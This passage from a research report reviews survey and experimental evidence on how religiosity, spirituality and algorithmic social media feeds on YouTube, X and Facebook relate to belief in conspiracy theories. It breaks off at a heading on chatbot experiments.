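The Smolensk theories concern a 2010 plane crash that killed many Polish officials and politicians. After adjustment for politics, none of the Polish correlations between religiosity and specific theories differed reliably from zero. The American correlations shrank but did not disappear.

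The surrogate hypothesis best fits the results on conspiracy mentality in Germany and Poland, where more religious people were slightly less suspicious. The German difference is tiny, about 49 people in every 100 instead of 50. These surveys also don't look separately at people who have left religion, so they can't test Jang's idea directly.

The American results depend partly on the choice of theories. The 2020 survey asked about the origin and treatment of COVID-19, vaccine side effects and climate change, all of which divided Republicans from Democrats. Political orientation had a correlation of 0.49 with these beliefs but only 0.28 with conspiracy mentality. Linear correlations can also mislead, because in many countries suspicion is higher at both political extremes than in the middle. Still, politics often matters more than religion. *Psychometric Properties of the Spanish Version of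 the Gender Ideology and LGBTQ+ Lobby Conspiracies Scale* (2026), a Chilean study of belief in an LGBTQ+ lobby plot, found that political orientation accounted for 18% of the variation in belief and religious participation for 7%.

Adjusting for politics can also hide a real effect of religion. If a congregation teaches its members conservative politics, and those politics make a conspiracy theory attractive, religion has contributed to the belief, but the adjusted estimate leaves that contribution out. Frenken and colleagues declined to interpret their adjusted figures causally.

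### Which kind of religion?

Results also depend on how researchers measure religion. In *Religion, spirituality, and susceptibility to conspiracy theories*, Jedinger and Siegers surveyed 831 German adults in June 2021 and found that self-described religiosity was unrelated to conspiracy belief or conspiracy mentality. *Conviction in the absence of proof* measured religiosity as the conviction that an almighty, all-knowing god intervenes in the world, and found that more religious people had a stronger conspiracy mentality and showed more support for COVID-19 conspiracy theories.

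Jedinger and Siegers thought the way people read religious teachings might matter more than whether they believed them. Their questionnaire distinguished people who accept the teachings as literally true from people who also read them literally but reject them as false, as some atheists do. Both groups accepted more specific conspiracy theories than other people did. People who denied any reality beyond this world but saw religious teachings as products of their history accepted fewer. Those who read the teachings literally and rejected them also scored higher than others on conspiracy mentality, a general tendency to suspect conspiracies, but those who accepted them as literally true did not.

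The researchers also found that frequent churchgoers had a weaker conspiracy mentality, and suggested that taking part in services builds trust in other people. This fits Patrick Horn's claim that a community can restrain suspicion, though trusting people may be more willing to go to church. Frequent churchgoers were slightly more accepting of specific conspiracy theories, but this difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for literal religious belief.

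Fundamentalism seems to matter more for conspiracy belief than how central religion is in someone's life. Jedinger and Siegers cite a study by Paweł Łowicki and colleagues that linked conspiracy belief to fundamentalism but not to the importance of religion. The correlation can look strong when the conspiracy theories themselves have religious content. *Religious Fundamentalism, Delusions, and Conspiracy Beliefs Related to the COVID-19 Pandemic* reports a correlation of 0.45 for such theories, but fundamentalists may have agreed with them partly for their religious content. The fundamentalists in that study also reported following the pandemic rules slightly more than other people, while people who accepted the religious conspiracy theories followed them slightly less.

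The sociologists Piotr Jabkowski and Mariusz Baranowski and their colleague Jan Domaradzki examined data from 37 European countries. According to Adam Mickiewicz University in Poznań, they found that religious people were more likely to believe medical conspiracy theories, and that religion seemed to matter most for medical scepticism in central and eastern Europe and the Balkans. Most other research covers mainly Christian populations, so it supports few conclusions about religion in general.

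### A shared style of thought

People could hold religious and conspiracy beliefs together without either causing the other. Someone who readily sees a purpose behind coincidences may be drawn to prayer, horoscopes and stories about a planned pandemic. Prayer and suspicion would then be correlated in a survey even if praying did not make anyone suspicious.

One proposed common cause of religious attitudes and conspiracy belief is a preference for intuition over careful reasoning. Jedinger and Siegers tested this with three puzzles. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, and people have to work out the price of the ball. Most people first think of ten cents, but the answer is five. Germans who solved more of the puzzles accepted fewer conspiracy theories. However, taking the puzzle scores into account hardly changed the link between religious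 attitudes and conspiracy belief, which the researchers had expected to disappear. Three puzzles may be too narrow a test, but the result counts against the simplest version of the idea.

Supernatural belief is more strongly correlated with conspiracy belief than religiosity is. In their 2021 American survey, Frenken and colleagues measured it with statements such as "Horoscopes are right too often for it to be a coincidence". Supernatural beliefs correlated at 0.41 with conspiracy mentality and 0.48 with belief in specific theories, and political orientation explained almost none of this. When the researchers controlled for both politics and supernatural beliefs, the correlation between religiosity and conspiracy mentality fell from 0.27 to 0.06, too small to distinguish from zero, and the correlation between religiosity and belief in specific theories fell from 0.36 to 0.12.

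A Polish survey points the same way. Główczyński, Dębski and Badura-Brzoza (2026), in *Forms of spirituality and their associations with conspiratorial thinking*, studied 1,100 people aged 18 to 25. They divided Catholics and atheists according to whether they had taken up, believed in or relied on practices such as astrology, tarot, crystal therapy or meditation outside organised religion. Everyone answered 15 general questions about conspiracies, which gave scores from 15 to 75. The averages were:

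- 33.2 for atheists without these practices
- 36.1 for Catholics without them
- 38.1 for atheists with them
- 41.5 for Catholics with them

The practices made a difference of about five points in both groups, compared with about three points between Catholics and atheists. That fits Ward and Voas's "conspirituality" better than a general link between faith and suspicion. But about 82% of the people with such practices were women, compared with about 52% of the others, and the researchers did not adjust for this. They also counted anyone who said yes to one question about one practice, so someone who meditated to relax could be grouped with a committed tarot reader.

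People who scored higher on self-discipline and virtues such as humility tended to have lower conspiracy scores. The correlation was −0.11 among Catholics and −0.30 among atheists without alternative practices. Horn might see this as support for his emphasis on formation, although the atheists cannot have acquired their discipline from a church they still belonged to.

The largest correlations in this field have little to do with religion. *The Conspiratorial Mind* (Bowes, Costello and Tasimi, 2023) pooled 170 studies with 158,473 participants. Conspiracy thinking correlated at 0.56 with seeing other groups as a threat, 0.39 with believing that the world is dangerous and −0.26 with trust. It correlated at 0.18 with seeing agents that are not there and 0.24 with seeing nonexistent patterns, which doesn't support Hesse and Weidemann's preference for agents as the common feature.

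### Does suspicion go beyond any one theory?

Conspiracy mentality is a useful idea only if people who suspect one plot tend to suspect others. *Measuring Individual Differences in Generic Beliefs in Conspiracy Theories Across Cultures* tested the Conspiracy Mentality Questionnaire and compared scores with belief in 33 specific theories. The correlations averaged 0.50 and ranged from 0.20 to 0.69. For 28 of the 33 theories, the questionnaire predicted belief better than measures of paranoia and unusual thinking did.

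However, general suspicion doesn't determine which theories a person will accept. In the 2013 Polish survey, belief in theories about Jews correlated at only 0.17 with belief in the Smolensk theories. Right-wing views were more strongly related to belief in the Smolensk theories, at 0.31.

*Denialist vs. warmist climate change conspiracy beliefs* (2025) compared "denialist" theories, in which the conspirators invent or exaggerate global warming, with "warmist" theories, in which they hide its seriousness. Belief in one was almost uncorrelated with belief in the other (−0.03), but people who scored high on general conspiracy belief were more likely to accept either. Conservatives leaned towards the denialist theories and away from the warmist ones. A reasonable interpretation is that general suspicion makes people readier to believe in a plot, while politics influences whom they blame.

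Some psychologists have made the bolder claim that suspicious people will accept theories that contradict each other. In 2012, Michael Wood, Karen Douglas and Robbie Sutton published *Dead and Alive*, based on two small groups of students. The more strongly students agreed that Diana, Princess of Wales, had faked her death, the more strongly they agreed that she had been murdered. Students who thought Osama bin Laden was already dead when American forces raided his compound in 2011 were also more likely to think he was still alive. The researchers attributed both results to a broader belief that the authorities are covering something up.

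But a positive correlation doesn't require anyone to believe both theories. Imagine that 100 people rate the two Diana theories from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree):

- 70 people give both theories a 1.
- 15 people give murder a 5 and the faked death a 2.
- 15 people give murder a 2 and the faked death a 5.

The correlation is 0.32, higher than many in this section, yet nobody agrees with both theories. The correlation is positive because the 70 people who firmly reject both score lower on each theory than the other 30 do on average.

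Jan-Willem van Prooijen and colleagues argued in *Just Dead, Not Alive* (2023) that the positive correlations in real surveys come mostly from people who reject both theories. The 2012 study therefore gives little reason to think that conspiracy believers routinely accept contradictions. Its explanation may still be partly right, because a person can be sure that officials are hiding something about Diana's death and think that murder and a faked death are both possible. On a scale of agreement, that uncertainty can easily look like self-contradiction.

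### Has conspiracy belief grown?

In 2022, the political scientist Joseph Uscinski and colleagues found no systematic evidence that belief in conspiracy theories, or conspiracy thinking in general, had increased. They compared American polls on 46 conspiracy theories, some covering half a century, and belief in six theories across six European countries. They also followed general conspiracy thinking in the United States from 2012 to 2021. If feeds had made whole societies more suspicious, these repeated surveys should have shown an increase.

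Polls on the assassination of John F. Kennedy are among the longest-running on any conspiracy belief. Gallup found that 52% of Americans believed in a conspiracy in 1963. The share reached 81% in 1976 and again in 2001, before Facebook existed, and was 65% in 2023. Matt Williams and colleagues questioned about 500 Australians and New Zealanders repeatedly over six months in 2021. They reported in 2024 that most people's views changed little and that belief in conspiracy theories did not generally increase.

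By contrast, Trauthig, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *The future of conspiracy theory scholarship*, describe a "rapid proliferation" of conspiracy theories, fuelled by digital platforms and generative AI. They point out that posts stay online and are easy to copy, and that feeds favour sensational material. Their examples include rumours after Hurricane Helene in 2024 and the Los Angeles fires in 2025. This is good evidence that conspiracy theories can spread quickly and widely, but the paper includes no series of surveys showing that more people believe them. It also defines conspiracy theories as false claims, a narrower definition than this report's. The two positions are compatible if the same suspicious part of the public now sees and shares much more material.

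Trauthig and colleagues also cite research finding more conspiracy belief in countries with weaker democracies, such as Nigeria, South Africa and Turkey. This could mean people there have more reason to suspect their rulers. A difference between countries at one time doesn't show that belief has risen in any of them.

Uscinski's general series began in 2012, when social media was already common, and ended before the public had ChatGPT, so it can't show what generative AI has done since. Pollsters also tend to ask about a theory only once it is well known, so they may miss its rise and record its decline. A theory could also gain influence without gaining believers, for example if government ministers joined the 10% of people who believe it. *Oedipus and the cabal* (2024), a psychoanalytic study of conspiracy culture, accepts the finding that belief is no more common than before, but treats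 its influence on society as a separate question that may be impossible to settle.

### What surveys miss

Most of these studies questioned each person once, so they can't show which belief or feeling came first. Shauna Bowes told PsyPost, a psychology news site, that anxious people may turn to conspiracy theories for comfort, but that the theories may also make people more anxious. Experiments can help separate cause from effect. *Reasons to believe* (Biddlestone, Green and colleagues, 2025) pooled 971 results from 279 studies of the motives behind conspiracy belief and found weaker links in experiments than in correlational studies. Part of the survey correlation may therefore come from other differences between people. But the experiments may also understate the effect, because feeling powerless for a few minutes in a laboratory is not the same as feeling powerless for years.

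Some people don't answer surveys sincerely. In 2013, the American firm Public Policy Polling found that 4% of voters agreed that shape-shifting reptilian people control the world. Some of them probably meant it, but others may have been joking, careless or annoyed by the question. Insincere answers matter most for rare beliefs. If 2% of people really hold a belief and another 4% say yes to anything, two thirds of its apparent believers don't hold it. People who agree with everything also create correlations between unrelated or contradictory statements. The Conspiracy Mentality Questionnaire is open to this problem because agreeing with any of its statements counts as suspicion.

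Surveys are weakest on small, committed groups. If one adult in 2,000 belonged to a movement, the American survey of 8,280 people would include about four members, too few to analyse. Główczyński and colleagues left out all 11 participants from faiths other than Catholicism because there were too few of them. The most committed believers may also refuse to take part, especially if they think pollsters are part of the conspiracy. Researchers who want to understand them usually have to meet them in person, as Leontii Zhivotovskii did in St Petersburg.

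## Do algorithmic feeds make people more conspiratorial?

Repeated polls show no general rise in conspiracy belief since feeds became common. But feeds could have made some people more suspicious while others grew less so for unrelated reasons. To test this, researchers have to separate what the algorithm shows people from what those people would have looked for anyway. They have done this mainly for political opinions. Their results suggest that a feed can shift some opinions within weeks, but they contain very little direct evidence about conspiracy belief.

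### How a feed ranks posts

Early Facebook and Twitter feeds showed people posts from accounts they had chosen to follow. Share buttons later let posts also spread from friend to friend and reach strangers. On TikTok's For You page, software picks many of the videos from accounts the user doesn't follow. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan traces this change in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*. He argues that the core software behind almost every large platform's feed predicts how likely a user is to react to each available post and puts the most likely first.

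X, formerly Twitter, published much of its code in March 2023. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, describe how the software put together a "For You" feed:

1. It collected about 1,500 posts, roughly half of them from accounts the user followed.
2. A simple statistical model discarded the least promising.
3. A neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples, predicted how likely the user was to like each remaining post, repost it, reply to it, watch its video or react against it. It drew on several thousand facts about the user, the author and the post.
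4. The software multiplied each probability by a fixed weight and added up the results. A reply had a weight of 13.5, a repost 1 and a like 0.5.
5. It put the posts in order of their scores.

X still describes its ranking as a weighted combination of predicted reactions, but it changes the weights. In August 2026 it published new ones that cut the weight of a reply from 13.5 to 5. Copying a post's link now counts as much as forty likes, according to the Russian news report *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026). YouTube switched from ranking videos by clicks to ranking them by expected watch time in 2012, because rewarding clicks had filled the site with misleading thumbnails. TikTok seems to combine likes, comments and viewing time.

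Suppose two videos about a town's power cut compete for the top place in a feed. In one, an inspector points at the burned transformer. In the other, a man asks why the lights went out just before a rally. The platform scores each video by adding the chance of a click, 0.05 points for each second it expects the user to watch, and ten times the chance of a share.

| Prediction | Inspector's video | Suspicious video |
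|---|---|---|
| Chance of a click | 10% (0.10 points) | 20% (0.20 points) |
| Expected seconds watched | 4 (0.20 points) | 10 (0.50 points) |
| Chance of a share | 0.5% (0.05 points) | 3% (0.30 points) |
| Score | 0.35 | 1.00 |

The suspicious video scores much higher, although nobody at the company has watched either video or heard of the town. The formula doesn't measure whether a video is true or suspicious. If people react as the software predicted, their reactions become new evidence that similar people will like the video too. Scores also differ between users. The nurse, who watches engineering videos, might see the inspector's video first. For the retired teacher, who has shared posts about vaccines and food prices, the suspicious video would probably score even higher than it does in the table.

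Another term in the formula could reverse the order. Suppose the platform also subtracts 40 times the chance that a user presses "not interested", and predicts a 2% chance for the suspicious video and 0.2% for the inspector's. The scores become 0.20 and 0.27, so the inspector's video ranks higher. Real platforms do something like this. Narayanan noted in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* that Twitter's 2023 formula gave predicted negative feedback a high weight, and that platforms often adjust their weights. An engagement-based feed can therefore favour suspicious posts without anyone intending it, but whether it does depends on the formula and the users.

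Li and Gao think the problem is adding the reactions together at all, because a post with few replies can then make up for it with many quick likes and reposts. Among posts with the same total number of reactions, replies made up 33% of the total for those linking to low-credibility websites and 46% for those linking to high-credibility ones. Li and Gao then simulated X's 2023 system using posts about the 2024 American election. Changing the weights did little to stop low-credibility posts from gaining exposure, and sometimes made things worse. Holding a post back until the software predicted it would get enough replies and quotations worked much better.

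The simulation helps explain how a ranking rule can spread low-credibility sources, but because its users are simulated, it can't show how reading the posts affects people. Li and Gao also treat a reply as a sign of careful thought, which may not be true of replies to political posts. They found that low-credibility posts don't necessarily attract more reactions overall, which weakens the common complaint that "lies get more engagement".

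### The feed as revelation

*In FYP We Trust* (Cotter, DeCook and colleagues, 2022) examines how people on the receiving end experience this process; FYP stands for the For You page. It uses the term "algorithmic conspirituality" for occasions when people find a personal, often revelatory meaning in a recommended post and explain its arrival as a kind of cosmic intervention. Ward and Voas had used "conspirituality" for a set of beliefs that people shared online, whereas in the newer idea people believe in the feed itself.

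The first example is a TikTok video in which a woman tells viewers that they asked her to remind them, when they needed it, not to live in fear. The message reads like a horoscope. She says she added no hashtags, caption or music, all of which help the software decide who should see a video, so its arrival seems even more like fate. A commenter who had stopped working a month earlier and was worried about money called the timing "immaculate". In the second example, a man recommends looking at a new date's For You page to learn what the person is really like. The third is a warning about miserable people, again without hashtags. One viewer who had just fallen out with somebody took it as proof that TikTok had overheard the conversation.

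Only the last of these reactions comes close to a conspiracy theory, and even that viewer seemed pleased. The examples show much more of the spiritual half of conspirituality than the conspiratorial half. They do show one of Barkun's three principles, that nothing happens by accident. The principle is partly correct here, because software selected the video for the viewer, but viewers are wrong about why. The comments can also make the timing look more uncanny than it is. If 200,000 people see a video about leaving a job and one in 200 has just left one, it will seem perfectly timed to 1,000 viewers, who are the most likely to comment.

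Cotter and colleagues collected the videos from their own feeds, narrowed them to about ten and chose three to illustrate the idea, so the examples don't show how common it is. They also think sincerity varies. Some users may believe in a mystical force, while others merely overestimate what the software can infer, and advertisers use the "if you're seeing this" format to promote sweepstakes. *I Was Told to Come Back and Share This* (2026), a study of TikTok users who describe near-death experiences, notes that video creators develop their own theories of how the feed works and adjust their posts to suit. Creators may sometimes say "This was meant for you" for that reason.

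Two abstracts from JCRT's 2026 conference offer broader interpretations. Darlage thinks that feeds hurry people into judgement and that a personalised stream shares features with revelation, including a hidden mechanism, signs that seem addressed to one person and the promise that scattered events will fit together. The South Asian blasphemy rumours that Hussain and Rajper describe are an extreme case of hurried judgement, since people can condemn someone over a cropped or years-old screenshot within one news cycle. Darlage proposes restoring time for judgement through delay, context, historical memory and communities that hold their members to account.

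Ghaderi is concerned about compound ignorance, the state of feeling sure without knowing. Classical logicians treated it as an individual failing, but she argues that feeds now produce it on a large scale because they reward certainty over inquiry. If she is right, corrections will often fail, because they mainly help people who sense that they don't know something.

These are interpretations, but they lead to predictions. If Darlage is right, people who must wait before they judge or share a post should end up less attached to suspicious explanations than people who scroll freely. Ghaderi's view implies that people with highly personalised feeds will become more confident without becoming more accurate. On both views, a feed should have some effect on people who had no special interest in conspiracy theories beforehand. If feeds only give existing believers what they already want, the belief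 comes before the revelation, and the feed doesn't explain the belief.

### What YouTube recommended

People most often accuse YouTube of leading viewers into conspiracy theories, and in 2018 the accusation had some basis. Faddoul, Chaslot and Farid (2020), in *A longitudinal analysis of YouTube's promotion of conspiracy videos*, collected more than eight million recommendations between October 2018 and February 2020. Every day they took the latest video from each of about 1,100 popular news and information channels, recorded the 20 videos YouTube suggested watching next, and kept the thousand most recommended. A program trained on clear-cut examples then estimated how likely each video was to be conspiratorial. In a check against human judgement, 78% of the videos it flagged were conspiratorial, and it flagged 86% of all the conspiratorial videos.

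In late 2018, almost 10% of the recommendations were conspiratorial, or about 6% when the researchers gave more weight to recommendations shown alongside popular videos. In January 2019, YouTube promised to recommend less of this material. The unweighted share fell to 3% by early June. The weighted share then rebounded, and ended about 40% below its level when YouTube made the promise.

YouTube seems to have made its changes largely channel by channel. Ten channels that had together supplied more than 20% of the conspiratorial recommendations dropped to under 0.5%, while five others, including Fox News and the Science Channel, rose from under 0.5% to 25%. YouTube was also much stricter about some subjects than others. The team found few recommended videos about a flat earth or miracle cures, which YouTube had named in public, and none about the new coronavirus. YouTube recommended videos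 about QAnon and prophecy much more often. Prophecy was one of the three main subjects, with videos that presented natural disasters as signs of the end times or described world leaders as incarnations of the Antichrist.

Faddoul and colleagues found that YouTube was more likely to recommend a conspiratorial video after another one, though this tendency weakened during 2019. They collected recommendations without any viewing history, so their results reflect YouTube's default suggestions rather than those shown to any real person. They expected someone with a history of watching such videos to see more of them. They described radicalisation as a serious problem that concerns only a fraction of users, and their audit can't show how many people clicked on the recommended videos or believed what they saw.

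An automated audit of a feed can't show how much the ranking software itself steers people toward conspiracy content. The software learns from its users, so if people who watch one video about chemtrails usually want another, the next recommendation may only reflect that demand. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025), a study of Twitter's feed, describes this as a common criticism of such audits and mentions one response, which is to use simulated users modelled on real ones.

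In 2024, Homa Hosseinmardi and colleagues published a study that separated the effect of YouTube's recommendations from that of users' own choices. Their bots first watched the same videos as a real person, so that YouTube would treat them like that person. One bot then kept copying the person's actual choices, while others followed YouTube's recommendations according to a fixed rule. On average, the bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan material than those copying the person, and the difference was largest for the heaviest consumers of partisan videos. When the bots switched to moderate videos, the suggestions beside each video stopped reflecting their earlier preferences after about 30 videos.

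The study covers political partisanship after YouTube's 2019 changes, so it doesn't show that the site was harmless when Faddoul and colleagues examined it in 2018. But it is evidence against the idea that YouTube's software has been steadily pushing ordinary viewers towards the extremes. Research on real viewers also supports this conclusion. In 2023, Annie Chen and colleagues found that the audience for extremist channels was small and consisted mostly of people who already scored high on racial and gender resentment. Many subscribed to these channels or reached them through links on other sites.

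In 2025, Naijia Liu and colleagues controlled the recommendations on a video site they had built to look like YouTube and filled with real YouTube videos. Across four experiments, they gave nearly 9,000 people either balanced or slanted suggestions. The slanted suggestions changed what people watched but had only limited effects on their views about policy. However, each person's exposure was short, and the researchers asked about policy rather than conspiracy theories.

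Surveys of conspiracy believers also suggest that people's choices matter. *YouNICon* (2023), a collection of nearly 600,000 videos from channels that had posted conspiracy material, cites a finding that the number of conspiracy theories people believe is most strongly correlated with use of the message boards 4chan and 8kun, followed by Reddit, Twitter and YouTube. 4chan and 8kun have no personalised feed. Their users go there on purpose and read more or less the same threads. But the paper also cites an audit that found YouTube's recommendations could trap viewers in "filter bubbles" on misinformation topics.

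### Rabbit holes without a push

People do seem to move from one conspiracy theory to the next, but ranking software need not cause these "rabbit holes". Tschofenig, Vicinanza and colleagues (2026), in *Conspiracy Theory Rabbit Holes Emerge via Interacting Contagions*, studied 7.6 million posts by 7,416 Twitter users during the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic. They used language models to identify when each person first publicly endorsed each of 15 conspiracy theories, rather than mocking or merely mentioning it.

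Immediately after endorsing one theory, people were nearly 20 times as likely to endorse another as users who had not yet endorsed any. The elevated risk lasted about 17 days after a first theory and about 38 days after a seventh. People tended to move between theories with similar content, such as those about Bill Gates and those about vaccines. Their contacts also influenced them, and increasingly so over time. Among people who had already endorsed at least one theory, those with four or more contacts sharing a new one were almost twice as likely to take it up as those with one. For a first theory, the effect of extra contacts soon levelled off.

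Tschofenig and colleagues conclude that each theory makes the next easier to accept, and that changes in belief passing between people can produce a rabbit hole without any special push from software. Their comparison of simulated models supports this, but everyone in the sample had used one of two hashtags calling the virus a hoax, so they were not typical users. The study also can't separate out the feed's influence, since Twitter's software helped to decide which friends' posts people saw. Public endorsement also differs from belief, since somebody may hold several theories for years and then post them all in one week.

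Jeffrey Epstein's death gave researchers a chance to study what happens when a platform suddenly shows a conspiracy forum to ordinary users. The financier died in a New York jail on 10 August 2019 while awaiting trial on sex-trafficking charges. Officials ruled his death a suicide, but many people doubted this, and posts from Reddit's conspiracy forum reached the site's homepage. *Effects of Mainstream Visibility on Conspiracy Communities* (Attanasio, Corso and colleagues, 2025) analysed almost 2.3 million posts and comments from 2019. It compared people who first posted in the month after the death with people who had arrived in the five weeks between Epstein's arrest and his death.

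People who joined after Epstein's death, when the forum was more visible, left sooner than earlier arrivals, and their language remained further from that of established members. Within each period, newcomers whose first post was about Epstein stayed longer than other newcomers. Attanasio and colleagues think sudden visibility works mainly as a filter, because many people look in and those who were already interested stay.

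This is one event on one site, and the two groups may have differed in other ways. The data also leave out people who read the forum without posting, some of whom may have become more suspicious. Still, the result counts against the idea that showing people conspiracy theories is enough to make them join a conspiracy movement.

### When researchers change the feed

Randomly assigning people to different feeds makes the groups similar at the start, so a later difference between them is probably due to the feed. Academics and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, ran the largest experiments of this kind around the 2020 American election.

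Andrew Guess and colleagues switched randomly chosen users to a chronological feed, which shows the newest posts first, for three months from late September. The final sample included 23,391 people on Facebook and 21,373 on Instagram. People with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources. But they had about the same political knowledge and hostility to the other party as people who kept the usual feed. In a second experiment, the researchers hid reshared posts. People then saw less material from untrustworthy sources, but again there was no detectable effect on their political attitudes.

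Brendan Nyhan and colleagues ran the experiment that came closest to measuring conspiracy belief. In a study of 23,377 Facebook users, they tested the effect of cutting content from politically like-minded sources by about a third. They found no detectable change in any of their eight measures of attitudes, one of which was belief in false claims. Later reviews, including *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a survey of research on how opinions spread, have treated this as strong evidence.

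In a related experiment, Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid some Facebook and Instagram users to deactivate their accounts for six weeks before the election. Facebook users who deactivated knew less general news, but may also have become slightly less likely to believe misinformation circulating online. The misinformation result comes from a secondary analysis, so it is suggestive at best. Even if it holds, it reflects the effect of giving up everything people do on Facebook, including talking to relatives, and not just the algorithmic ranking.

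Critics of the 2020 experiments have focused on their timing. In 2024, Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues pointed out that after the November election Facebook made emergency changes to its ranking to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud. The comparison group, who kept the usual algorithmic feed while others got a chronological one, therefore saw less misinformation than in a normal month, which could make the algorithm look safer than it normally is. Facebook has changed its ranking at other times too. *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (2026) reports that these updates immediately and lastingly changed the share of political posts in people's feeds. An experiment therefore tests only the version of the algorithm in use at the time.

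A second difficulty would remain even if Facebook had changed nothing. By 2020 most participants had used algorithmic feeds for years. If a feed leads people to follow new accounts or take up new opinions, turning it off in September won't make them unfollow the accounts or drop the opinions by December. Researchers need to see what happens when people turn an algorithmic feed on.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, ran an experiment on X in the summer of 2023 without the company's cooperation. X let users choose between a chronological feed and an algorithmic one. The researchers recruited active American users through the polling company YouGov, randomly assigned each to one of the two feeds, and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. The experiment was completed by 4,965 people. About three quarters had been using the algorithmic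 feed beforehand, so the researchers could test the effects of both turning it on and turning it off.

Turning it off made no difference to anyone's politics, which matches the results from Facebook. Turning it on did. Among people who had started with the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithmic one became more conservative in several ways:

- They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to share Republican priorities on policy.
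- They were 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky.
- They were more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, at 25.2% compared with 19.6%.

The last of these results is the closest to conspiracy belief. Participants were asked, among other things, whether the investigations were an attempt to stop Trump's campaign. Someone who says yes is attributing a hidden motive to prosecutors, which is one part of a conspiracy theory, but doesn't have to believe that they coordinated in secret. The result may also have nothing to do with general suspicion, since a person who comes to like Trump more will probably think worse of those who investigate him.

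Gauthier and colleagues also found that news organisations made up 26.7% of posts in the chronological feed but 11.3% in the algorithmic one, while the share from political activists rose from 21.5% to 27.3%. People who switched to the algorithmic feed began to follow more conservative activists, so their chronological feeds also came to contain more conservative posts. This would explain why turning the algorithm off had no effect on people who had used it for years. The smaller share of news also gives Darlage limited support, since people who see fewer news reports may be slower to come across a rival explanation, though the experiment didn't test this.

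The effects were modest, at about 0.12 of a standard deviation for all the questions on policy and current events combined. The average person who switched would stand at about the 55th percentile of the comparison group. The evidence comes from the 1,206 people who had begun with the chronological feed, a minority who had deliberately avoided the algorithmic one. They were older and better educated than the other users. Adjusting for such differences did not change the results, but people who choose a chronological feed may also differ in ways that surveys don't record, such as wanting more control. The results also come from one platform under one owner, so they are not evidence that feeds in general push people to the right or in any other direction.

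Neither switch affected how much people disliked the other party, but a different experiment on X did, by changing the ranking within the feed. Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,256 users during the 2024 presidential campaign and had them install a browser extension. For ten days, a language model identified posts that expressed hostility to political opponents or contempt for democracy, and the extension moved them up or down. People who saw fewer of these posts felt about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more felt colder by a similar amount.

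A more hostile feed might also make people more conspiratorial, because Bowes and colleagues' meta-analysis found that seeing other groups as a threat was among the strongest correlates of conspiracy thinking. But that correlation doesn't mean that a two-point change in one attitude will change the other. Nobody has yet shown the whole chain from the ranking of posts, through hostility, to belief in a conspiracy.

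The largest independent experiment so far also aimed at polarisation. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) assigned 9,386 social media users in 2024 either to their ordinary feeds or to one of five alternative rankings. Four of these were meant to reduce polarisation, for example by promoting posts that challenge political stereotypes, and the fifth added news. According to the paper's subtitle, the main result was less polarisation without any loss of engagement. If that is right, platforms could make their feeds less divisive and still keep users engaged. The experiment doesn't show whether ordinary feeds make people more conspiratorial.

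Researchers have measured votes, feelings about political parties, knowledge, policy views and occasionally belief in false claims. None of these experiments had conspiracy mentality as its main outcome, although participants could answer the five statements of the Conspiracy Mentality Questionnaire in less than a minute. The experiments also have not tested how soon people make up their minds or how sure they are afterwards, the two questions Darlage and Ghaderi care about most.

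### Slow effects and heavy users

The experiments lasted between ten days and three months and mostly reported average effects, so they could have missed harm that builds up slowly or affects only a few people.

If a feed raised the share of its users who believe in some plot by half a percentage point every three months, a three-month experiment with 10,000 people in each group would usually miss the effect. With 20% of each group believing in the plot at the start, the margin of error on the difference between the groups would be about 1.1 points. Over ten years at the same rate, however, the share would rise by 20 points. Conspiracy mentality, like party loyalty, may also take a long time to shift. The University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* suggests slow change as a possible reason why the X experiment changed opinions on current issues but not partisanship.

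Yet an increase of 20 points would probably show up in polls. Uscinski and colleagues' long-running surveys found no systematic growth near that size, even though algorithmic feeds spread during the years they cover. Any slow effect on everybody must therefore be small, or something else must have cancelled it out. Short-term effects also may not accumulate. People forget posts, get bored with a subject and come across other opinions, so an effect of half a point after three months could still be half a point after ten years.

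Effects on heavy users are harder to detect. If a feed raised belief in a plot from 10% to 40% among 1% of its users and left the rest unaffected, the average would rise by only 0.3 points, which no experiment described here could detect. But two groups of 10,000 people would each include about 100 of these vulnerable users. If researchers knew in advance who they were, the difference between 10 believers in one group and 40 in the other would be obvious. Researchers could look for such an effect among people who watch conspiracy videos for several hours a day, or who have recently started to, but they would have to recruit these people specially.

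Randomised trials also change the feed for only a small number of people. A participant with a chronological feed still has friends who read algorithmic ones, and video creators still make whatever the algorithm rewards. Narayanan, in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, similarly describes platforms as complex systems in which designers, users and creators keep adapting to one another. American politicians, for instance, learned to be less civil because uncivil posts attracted more attention. If feeds have made conspiracy theories more profitable to produce, people in every group of the experiment will see more of them, and comparing the groups won't reveal the increase.

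All of these effects are possible, but a study's failure to rule them out is not evidence for them. The same short trials would also miss a feed that slowly made people less suspicious, for example by showing them a wider range of sources than they would choose. That is about as plausible as the opposite, since YouTube's recommendations to simulated users were on average more moderate than people's own choices. Anyone who believes in a large, slow effect has to explain why it doesn't appear in the polls. If the effect is instead concentrated in a small group, its proponents should be able to say who is affected so that researchers can check.

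## Can AI chatbots talk people into conspiracy beliefs, or out of them?

Experiments on chatbots have often measured conspiracy belief directly, unlike those on feeds. A feed can only choose among existing posts, whereas a chatbot writes a new reply to each message, so it could either encourage a user's suspicion or argue against it. Experiments since 2024 show that chatbots can do both, depending largely on their instructions.

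### Talking believers out of a theory

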